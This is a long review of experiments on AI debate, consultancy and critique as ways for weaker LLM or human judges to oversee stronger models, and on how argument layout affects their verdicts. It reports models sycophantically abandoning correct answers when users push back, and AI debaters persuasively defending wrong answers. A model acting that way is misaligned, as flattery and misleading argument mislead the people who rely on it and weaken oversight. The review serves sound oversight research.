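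| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate over consultancy | Errors in consultancy | Errors in debate without rebuttals | Errors in full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
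| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in the first three pairings but not in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so the overall range is about 7 to 16 points. Error rates fell as macro-F1 rose, so the improvement was not just a more even split of verdicts. Most of it came from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions. Extra text alone does not explain the improvement, since adding a second independent consultant did not significantly help the larger Qwen pair's judge and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

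Debate without rebuttals gave nearly all of the benefit of full debate. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the problems. For the larger Qwen pair, rebuttals changed 36 of 976 verdicts and raised the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to +2.0 points for that change, so rebuttals probably did not prevent many errors there. The effect on the logic puzzles is less certain. With Claude Opus, rebuttals changed seven of 119 verdicts, and the interval for the change in error rate is roughly −5 to +4 points. Full debate also cost about twice as much per puzzle, at $1.55 compared with $0.76 without rebuttals.

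The rebuttals did affect the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, making it more lenient but not more accurate. They switched 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its error rate changed by only 0.2 points.

The effect may be small partly because the critics raised few false objections. An AI's reply is most useful when the critic has attacked a correct answer. In the three pairings that gained from debate, critics attacked correct answers in fewer than 4% of cases. In the footbridge dispute, by contrast, the critic attacks all three claims and the AI has an answer each time. A critic that had to object to everything would presumably make more mistakes for the proposer to correct, so the result may not extend to debates with assigned sides.

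A good reply does not always show the judge who is right, either. In one programming problem, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a step that lowers a counter, and reported the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A judge would have to run through the program to know which of them was right, wherever the reply appeared on the page.

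### Checking an objection or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's claim as something to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained, and neither held in the other two.

To study the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning. A judge counted as checking if it did work of its own, such as tracing the code, testing a new input or deriving the puzzle's rule again. Repeating a debater's claim did not count. The table shows how often the judges checked when their verdict was correct.

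| Judge | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 25% | 53% |

When a critic appeared, the two judges that gained nothing from debate did much less checking. They seem to have substituted the critic's opinion for their own work. They checked more often with rebuttals than without, but their error rates did not fall significantly. The figures come from a single AI reviewer whose reliability no person had tested. The samples were also small, with 51 to 89 verdicts behind each figure for the programming judges. Only the large gaps, such as the fall from 82% to 16%, deserve much confidence.

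In one programming problem, a program had to build a tree with n points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The critic argued that the total could never be less than 2n − 1, but the program accepted any total from n upwards. The judge tried three points and a total of three, worked out that the smallest possible total was five, and correctly rejected the program. Without the critic, the same judge had rerun the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program.

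In the other problem, the critic's final speech correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of test results that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence. The decisive objection was the last thing the critic wrote, so distance in the transcript and forgetting are both unlikely explanations for the error.

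A judge's own checking can also introduce errors. A Qwen judge once rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, because of a bug it had invented. The line before the supposed bug prevented that problem. The judge was instructed to verify every solution independently, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to make up a fault.

Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect how capable the models are. A further test supports the idea that the gap between critic and judge matters. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was also debating, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors alone.

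### One round and several, with the source text hidden or visible

Earlier experiments also found little benefit from extra rounds, but in many of them the judge could not read the text that the question was about. The most common test was QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions about long texts. A one-round simultaneous debate contains no direct rebuttals, so comparing one round with several also tests whether rebuttals help.

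| Experiment | Judges | Could they see the source text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022), one and two rounds | People | At least in part | No significant gain in accuracy from debate |
| Michael and colleagues (2023), judge decides when to stop | People | Only quotations | Debate between people beat consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and models | Only quotations | No gain from more rounds |
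| Kenton and colleagues (2024), one and three rounds | Models | Only quotations in three tasks; no hidden text in six | No significant effect of extra rounds |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026), with and without rebuttals | Models | Yes, the full problem and solution | No measurable loss without rebuttals |

In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, neither one nor two rounds of arguments by human debaters significantly helped the judges. Accounts differ on what those judges could see. Elasky's team lists the experiments among those where judges could see the passage, while Carro and colleagues describe short debates in which judges lacked full access to the information.

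When judges can't see the text, a debater can help them simply by quoting the right sentence. In Kenton's three reading tasks, judges did better with a debate than with the question alone, but they did best when they could read the article. On tasks without hidden text, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when they answered directly. Kenton and colleagues point out that quotations alone helped Khan's judges more than quotations combined with arguments. In an experiment with a hidden text, debate may therefore seem to improve the judge's reasoning when the debaters have mainly supplied missing evidence.

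Khan's result on rounds fits this explanation. If both debaters can produce their best quotations in the first speech, later speeches add little. Kenton and colleagues suggested that QuALITY questions may offer no advantage to a debater who points out flaws in the opponent's answer. Such questions are a poor test of where to place rebuttals, because judging the answers may not require any rebuttals.

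The best evidence for rebuttals comes from the experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which skilled people argued over a text the judges could not see, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round. But the judges chose when to stop, and they may have stopped early on questions where the wrong answer looked obvious, so a second round might not have corrected those verdicts. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. Rebuttals may help only if the debater is good at finding the weak point in an argument and the judge will examine it.

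Kenton and colleagues looked at 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, half of them on a logic task called PrOntoQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Putting that rebuttal directly under the faulty step might have helped the judge compare the two, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

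## Language-model judges given the same arguments in different arrangements

No published experiment appears to have given a language-model judge the same claims, objections and replies once in blocks and once interleaved, though this would be easy to do. Researchers have instead varied whether a counterargument arrives with an answer or in a later message, which of two cases comes first, whether the judge reads a debate whole or speech by speech, and whether the judge works from a graph. These changes can alter many verdicts, but where there was a right answer, accuracy usually changed much less.

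### A counterargument beside the answer or after it

Chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy. Yet the same models also judge competing answers, apparently with some success. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the arrangement of the arguments explains the difference. They had eight models answer 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets, with written reasoning. The sets covered common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they then picked out questions on which another model had disagreed, which gave 3,569 pairs of conflicting answers. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the other model's was right in the rest.

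The model that had written the original answer then chose between the two. In the side-by-side version, one message contained the question and both answers, labeled "First Response" and "Second Response". In the follow-up version, the original answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user replied with the challenger's full reasoning.

| Model | Accepts challenge, side by side | Accepts challenge, follow-up | Implied accuracy, side by side | Implied accuracy, follow-up |
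|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.7% | 36.5% | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.0% | 34.4% | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.1% | 74.6% | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 37.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 86.0% | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6% | 65.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4% | 77.9% | 67.9% | 61.2% |
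| **Average** | **43.6%** | **56.1%** | **62.6%** | **61.0%** |

The accuracy columns are estimates from the published acceptance rates. If c is the share of original answers that were right, Fc the acceptance rate when the original was right, and Fi the rate when it was wrong, then

```
accuracy = c × (1 − Fc) + (1 − c) × Fi
```

When the arguments were shown side by side, GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 13.4% of the wrong challenges and 39.7% of the right ones, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.5 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.397 = 0.63. The formula ignores the few cases in which a model abandoned a right answer for a third option. Where the published figures allow a check, this omission makes the estimate 0.5 to 2 percentage points too high.

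On average, models accepted challenges 12.5 points more often in the follow-up than side by side. Their accuracy fell by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.3 points, because they gave up more right answers but also corrected more wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout accounted for the whole loss, while the other six models averaged 61.7% side by side and 61.9% in the follow-up. GPT-4o mini accepted fewer challenges in the follow-up, but its accuracy barely changed.

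Kim and Khashabi summarise the same data with a "correction rate", Fi minus Fc, which was 24.6 points in the side-by-side layout and 21.1 in the follow-up. They advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation, but their results support that advice for two of the eight models.

The experiment has several problems as a test of layout. Both versions were block layouts, with the challenger's whole argument after the whole original answer, so the distance between the two arguments hardly changed. The challenger had also written without seeing the original answer, so there were no objections to particular claims to move. The challenger's argument appeared as an anonymous second response in the side-by-side version but as the user's own message in the follow-up. The side-by-side prompt also included an instruction to analyse both lines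 of reasoning before answering, while the follow-up prompt called for only a letter. Reasoning first could by itself make a model less likely to give way.

The speaker's tone alone can have a larger effect than either arrangement. When the user's follow-up asked the model to assess an answer and gave only its letter, models accepted 24.1% of the challenges. When the follow-up instead asserted an answer, such as "The answer should be C", they accepted 84.5%. Neither message gave a reason. The correction rates were 15.2 and 17.1 points respectively, so the 60-point rise in acceptance hardly changed how well the models told right challenges from wrong ones.

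### Newer models in the same situation

Those eight models are now old. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran a related comparison on newer models, using 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Each model first decided each case from the facts and the legal question. It then received an argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt that did not mention its decision or as the user's reply to that decision. The ranges below cover two reasoning settings or two versions of each model.

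| Model | Changed its decision, fresh prompt | Changed its decision, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

The Claude models gave way far more often in conversation than in a fresh prompt, whereas GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B gave way less often. GPT-4o mini's result in the earlier study therefore looks less unusual, and a finding about one family of models is a poor guide to another. The comparison changed more than the arrangement, because the follow-up included the model's own earlier response and the fresh prompt did not. It also can't measure accuracy, since Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no agreed right answer.

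A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a design that controls for this by replaying the same conversation word for word with nine kinds of pressure from the user, and once without pressure. Kim and Khashabi's experiment had no such control.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) varies the timing of a false medical claim across 1.2 million trials. The user makes the claim either in the first question or after the model has answered. Trials of the second kind count only if the model's first answer was right, so they measure how often the model abandons a correct answer. Trials of the first kind measure how often the model gives a wrong answer that matches the claim, including when it would have made that mistake anyway. A difference between the two rates would therefore reflect more than the timing of the claim.

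### Swapping two cases

Most research on arrangement concerns position bias when judges compare two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of those judges favoured the first answer.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem on a much larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 verdicts. Two of its measures are easy to confuse. As *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains, position consistency is how often a judge picks the same answer after the two answers swap positions, and preference fairness is how far its choices favour one position. A judge that guesses will be inconsistent without favouring either position. A third measure, repetition stability, concerns whether a judge repeats its verdict when given the same input again.

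Shi and colleagues concluded that position bias is not just chance and that it varies considerably between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and only weakly on length. Presumably judges rely on position most when the answers seem about equally good. If so, the bias is likely to matter in disputes where a capable AI defends a wrong answer well. The weak effect of length does not settle whether layout matters more for long answers, because swapping the order of two answers leaves each one intact.

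Suttle and Lillis provide newer figures from court cases. They gave 20 model set-ups an argument for each party, then reversed the order. The reversal changed 11% of the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% of those of GPT-5.1, and 16% to 18% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest share was 58%, for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. That model chose the party presented first 51% of the time, so its verdicts were unstable but did not favour either position. The figures for each judge show that seven of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured one position, two the first and five the second.

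Some of these verdicts would probably have changed without any reversal. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases repeatedly without any arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. Suttle and Lillis use the remaining 8% as the baseline for the reversals. But two runs can disagree when either gives an unusual verdict, so they could differ up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time. Only 11% of Gemini's verdicts changed with the order, so the order may not have affected it at all. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, the same calculation gives at most 6%, against 18% after the reversal, which suggests a real effect. Repeating each prompt with the same arguments in the same order would have given a better baseline.

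### Shuffling a whole debate

Of these experiments, Sanayei and colleagues' comes closest to changing the distance between an objection and its target, because it moved individual arguments. They turned argument graphs into plain numbered lists that didn't show which arguments attacked or supported which, and asked models to rank the arguments by strength. They then compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, the scoring rule from formal argumentation, produces from the full graph. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

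The material consisted of the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 shorter debates from the DebatePedia collection. For one model, Llama 3 70B, the researchers also shuffled each debate five times using topological sorts, which preserve the direction of every link but can put unrelated arguments between linked ones. The table shows the agreement with QuAD before and after shuffling.

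| Prompt | Jury play, original | Jury play, shuffled | DebatePedia, original | DebatePedia, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| One worked example | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Three worked examples | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Step by step | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Step by step, one example | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Step by step, three examples | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

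Agreement fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the plain prompt on the jury play, where agreement was already very low. Averaged over the six prompts, agreement fell from 0.24 to 0.16 on the play and from 0.25 to 0.09 on DebatePedia. Some individual drops are too small to mean much. For instance, the fall from 0.32 to 0.29 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.15 reported for the shuffled debates.

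Sanayei and colleagues think the models use the flow of conversation to work out which arguments belong together, and make mistakes when that flow is broken up. That would fit the theory that layout affects verdicts by causing judges to miss connections between arguments. A separate test offers some support. Four models listed the links in debates kept in their original order, and the prompts that recovered more links also tended to produce better rankings. On DebatePedia, the F1 score for recovered links rose from 0.31 with step-by-step instructions alone to 0.71 with three worked examples. The researchers did not report how many links Llama recovered after the shuffling, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

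Lower agreement with QuAD does not necessarily mean worse judgment. QuAD gave every argument the same starting weight, so a model that correctly gave a false argument less weight would have lost agreement. Shuffling is also a poor substitute for a designed layout, because it neither keeps each reply next to its objection nor groups each side's arguments together. The result is a reason to avoid scattering linked arguments, but it cannot show which of those two layouts is better.

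### Reading speech by speech

A designer can also keep the order and change how much the judge reads at once. In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT analysed a debate one speech at a time. It received its own notes on the earlier speeches with each new one, and at the end it chose a winner from the notes instead of the transcript. An interleaved page may lead a judge to work in a similar way, settling each point before moving on.

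In one test, ChatGPT judged 100 online debates in which users of the site had voted for a winner. The researchers scored a win for one side as 0, a tie as 50 and a win for the other side as 100, then measured the typical error (root mean square error). The error was 51.2 when ChatGPT read the whole debate and 48.7 when it read speech by speech, both slightly worse than the 48.2 it would have got by declaring every debate a tie. When ChatGPT also assessed arguments, sources and language separately, the errors fell to 45.0 and 41.8 respectively.

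The other test used 22 competition debates between four teams. Most exceeded ChatGPT's input limit, so the comparison was with GPT-4, which could process them in full.

| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole debate | 35% |
| ChatGPT, speech by speech | 30% |
| ChatGPT, speech by speech with separate criteria | 52% |
| Random choice of team | 43% |

The last row follows from how Liang and colleagues counted winners. Two teams won in 16 of the debates, and naming either counted as correct. Always choosing the first opposition team would have been right in 16 of 22 debates, or 73%. The best system's 52% is therefore less impressive than the comparison with GPT-4's 35% suggests, especially with only 22 debates.

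GPT-4 named the team that spoke last in 56 of 66 verdicts, an extreme case of the last speaker's advantage. The speech-by-speech judge with separate criteria spread its choices fairly evenly over the four teams. Experiments with people would suggest the opposite, since people tend to favor what they heard last when they judge step by step. But the two judges were different models, so the reading method may not explain the difference. Context windows have also grown since early 2024, so a debate of 15,000 tokens no longer needs to be split to fit. Both tests measured whether the judge could tell who had won the debate, not who was right.

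### Graphs that the model builds

If models miss the links between arguments in flat text, one remedy is to have them write the links down. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a model write one argument for a claim and one against it, and rate the strength of each. A formula related to QuAD then computed the claim's final score, and the system called the claim true if the score exceeded 0.5. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, its supporting argument is rated 0.8 and its attacking argument is rated 0.6. The difference of 0.2 moves the score a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.6. In a deeper version, each of the two arguments has one argument supporting it and one attacking it, so the graph includes replies to the objection.

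The researchers tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The figures below are averages of the 21 published results for each method.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.4% |
| The model's stated confidence in the claim | 65.7% |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | 68.1% |
| Graph, starting from the model's confidence | 66.0% |
| The same with a second layer of arguments | 65.4% |
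| Graph, starting from a neutral 0.5 | 60.4% |
| The same with a second layer of arguments | 61.6% |

The graph that started from the model's confidence did about as well as the confidence alone, so the arguments added almost nothing to accuracy. When the claim started at 0.5 and the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy was about five points lower. A second layer made little difference, like the rebuttals in the recent debate experiments. The larger GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only on medical claims, scored 85% with a direct answer and 83% with the best graph.

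Once such a graph exists, however, the order of the arguments cannot affect the verdict. A person can also see which rating produced a mistake. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had rated a fallacious objection at 0.9. Lowering that rating to 0.5 reversed the verdict. The person still has to notice that the objection is fallacious, and a mistaken correction would change the verdict just as easily.

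*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) tested argument maps with two current models. Its chat system shows a map next to each answer, in one of four styles. Logical maps connect formulas by rules of inference, and Toulmin maps separate a claim from its grounds and possible rebuttals. Weighted maps show support and attack with a confidence for each argument, and Bayesian maps use probabilities. In automatic mode, the system picks a style or shows no map. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HellaSwag (common sense, 1,000 questions), the multiple-choice part of HLE (very hard academic questions, 563) and StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning, 682).

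| Model and test | Written reasoning, no map | Logical | Toulmin | Weighted | Bayesian | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | | | | | | |
| HellaSwag | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | | | | | | |
| HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
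| HLE | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that maps cause no systematic loss of accuracy, and there is no sign of a general gain either. Ordinary written reasoning averages 65.1% over the six rows, and the map styles and automatic mode all average between 64.4% and 64.7%. Individual results vary more. DeepSeek's five-point drop on StrategyQA with weighted maps exceeds its margin of error of about four points, while Claude's three-point gain on HLE with Bayesian maps is well within its margin of five.

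These figures describe a model that writes a map while working out its own answer. Judging someone else's dispute from a finished map is a different task. The map may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Users can challenge a map by changing a confidence level or adding or removing an argument, and the model must then adopt the changes or defend its original map. Such a challenge is a follow-up turn from the user, and several models readily gave way in follow-up turns, so adopting an edit does not show that the edit was right.

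Nowak and colleagues have not yet tested the maps on people. They plan to insert errors into the reasoning and see whether a map helps people find them.

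## Trials of AI critiques and debates with human judges

Most researchers who have shown AI arguments to human judges tested whether the arguments help, not where on the page to put them. Only one study described below moved the same comments to different positions, and it used mock reader comments instead of an AI's objections. The other trials varied what people read, how much they read, or what they could do with it. They still show how often people abandon an answer when an AI argues against it, and how much that changes when a second AI argues back.

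### Reading a finished debate

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. In one example, participants first said whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea looked unworkable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

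The screen showed which debater defended which statement, followed by three rounds of speeches of up to 100 words each. With A for Debater 1 and B for Debater 2, the reading order was:

```
A1 B1 | A2 B2 | A3 B3
```

The debaters wrote each round simultaneously, to avoid the second-speaker advantage that the team had found in 2025.

Simultaneous writing still leaves the two sides in unequal positions on the page. A2 can answer B1, which comes directly before it. B2 can answer A1, but B1 and A2, up to 200 words together, come between them. Only Debater 1's rebuttals therefore directly follow their targets, though Debater 2 has the last word. Both debaters knew the opposing statement from the start, so they could attack it in the first round. The team prepared every debate in two versions, with the speeches in each round swapped.

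Swapping the two sides changes their order but not their words, so comparing accuracy between the two versions would directly show the effect of order. The researchers report accuracy for each order for language models but not for people. Some small models depended heavily on order. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 68% to 27%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy did not differ significantly. People could resemble either kind of model, although the human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also did better when the correct side spoke first.

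The best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of the trial's 507 human judgments. Two more groups read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. The table lists the groups that answered the same question before and after.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
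| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The first group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, which left more room for improvement. Its final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%, so it was not clearly better than guessing. Across all three debate groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points, with an interval of about 5 to 16, is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the first row.

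The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The combined debate groups did about 13 points better than the consultancy group, which lost 2.5 points, but the interval runs from −3 to +28. The comparison also cannot isolate layout, because people in the consultancy group typed questions to the AI in a chat window, while those in the debate groups read a finished text with twice as many speeches. It does show that confidence tracks accuracy poorly, since consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving overall accuracy. In the first debate group, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

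Debate seemed to help most when people began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among those who began with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is significant on its own.

### Questioning the debaters

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges took part in the debate. They assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Of the 68 people recruited, half held mainstream views and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

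Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence. In each of three rounds, the judge then read each debater's argument in turn and typed a question or comment. GPT-4o played both debaters and could cite web pages from a collection that included misinformation. Judges could not consult the scientific articles behind the claims. Consultancy followed the same steps with a single AI.

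Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. The trial does not establish that debate helps judges with mainstream views more than it helps sceptics. Judges with mainstream views ended 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the gap for sceptics was under 5 points and not significant, but the difference between those two gaps was not significant either (p = 0.13).

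A more serious problem with the comparison is that all the judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had more practice with the task and may have been better at weighing any argument. Their first answers were only two points more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, so they did not start with much more knowledge.

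The table, based on the published figures, shows how often judges gave up their first answer when an AI consultant argued the opposite. It also shows how often they did so in a debate, where one AI attacked the answer and another defended it.

| Judge's first answer | Prior belief | Gave it up, consultant opposed | Gave it up, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mainstream | 61% | 13% |
| Right | Sceptical | 39% | 17% |
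| Wrong | Mainstream | 78% | 43% |
| Wrong | Sceptical | 72% | 46% |

With both belief groups combined, a lone AI that was wrong talked judges out of a right answer in 51% of 140 sessions, compared with 15% of 283 sessions when another AI answered it. Judges also gave up wrong answers less often when a second AI argued back, in 45% of sessions instead of 75%. The opposition weakened wrong arguments more than right ones, which is what an overseer would want.

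The trial did not vary the position of the arguments, but it is relevant to layout because a reply does more than give the judge extra text to read. If a designer hides the AI's replies behind a link, or puts them so far down that a judge stops before reaching them, the judge may be in nearly the same position as one facing a lone consultant. Selection and practice could account for part of the difference, though their effects would have to be large to explain a fall from 51% to 15%.

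### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

An early study of critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people identified more flaws when an AI critic helped them. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained critics on computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. Teams of a critic and a human reviewer caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Both studies varied who supplied the criticism, so neither shows where a criticism should go. They do suggest that a person who screens an AI's objections before the verdict can remove some false ones without losing many true ones.

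In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking a factual claim saw either one AI explanation supporting the AI's own conclusion or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. People did significantly better with two explanations when the single explanation was wrong, but when it was right, seeing two lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%. People who saw one explanation could simply adopt the AI's answer, while those who saw two had to choose, and the explanation for the wrong side was often convincing.

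Whether showing the pair makes people more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the pair always lowers accuracy by 14 points on the questions the AI gets right. If the AI is right half the time, the pair raises overall accuracy once it adds more than 14 points on the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the pair has to add more than 56 points there, and at 90% it would have to add more than 126, which is impossible. A display that helps people when the AI is often wrong can therefore make them less accurate when it is usually right. In the 2023 study, the pair did not significantly improve on showing people retrieved passages without an explanation. The study changed the content along with the arrangement, so it tests whether to show the opposing case but doesn't test where to put it.

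Retrieved passages also did well in a much larger project at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the accuracy of sentences from the company's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, against 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided people. On 280 sentences where its confidence was low, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for people. The team therefore accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was high and sent the other sentences to people, which brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

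They then tried ten forms of assistance with different groups of raters. Each form showed some of the AI fact-checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, judgment and confidence. Showing the AI's reasoning, judgment and confidence led to over-reliance, meaning that raters followed the AI when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy with this help reached 91.3%. If raters were still handling the same 280 sentences, their accuracy on them must have risen to about 85%.

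In the footbridge dispute, this would favour putting stills from the drone film beside the objection that nobody looked under the deck, and leaving out any line saying that the AI has refuted that objection. The experiments varied the contents of the display rather than their position, so they help show what to put under a claim, but not whether that is the best place for it. Jain and colleagues also found that as raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading displays lowered their accuracy. A layout that works in a one-hour trial might also fail with people who review AI answers every day.

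Measuring over-reliance requires a group that answers the same questions unaided, because high agreement with a wrong AI does not by itself prove that the display did harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, people adopted its wrong answer more often than not, yet they were, if anything, slightly more accurate than people without help (by 5.3 points, not significant). Presumably many who adopted the wrong answer would have been wrong anyway.

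### Comments beside the passage or in a list

The closest thing to a test of interleaving with fixed content comes from research on online reading. Chen, Han and Zhong (2025), in *Embedding User Comments into Long-Form Reading*, wrote comments for long articles and tied each one to a particular sentence. Their 24 participants used four layouts, with a different article for each:

| Layout | Where the comments appeared |
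|---|---|
| Text-End | In a list after the article |
| Sentence-End | Directly after the sentence they discussed |
| Between-Line | In a separate block between lines of text |
| Click-to-Show | In a side panel, once the reader selected a marked sentence |

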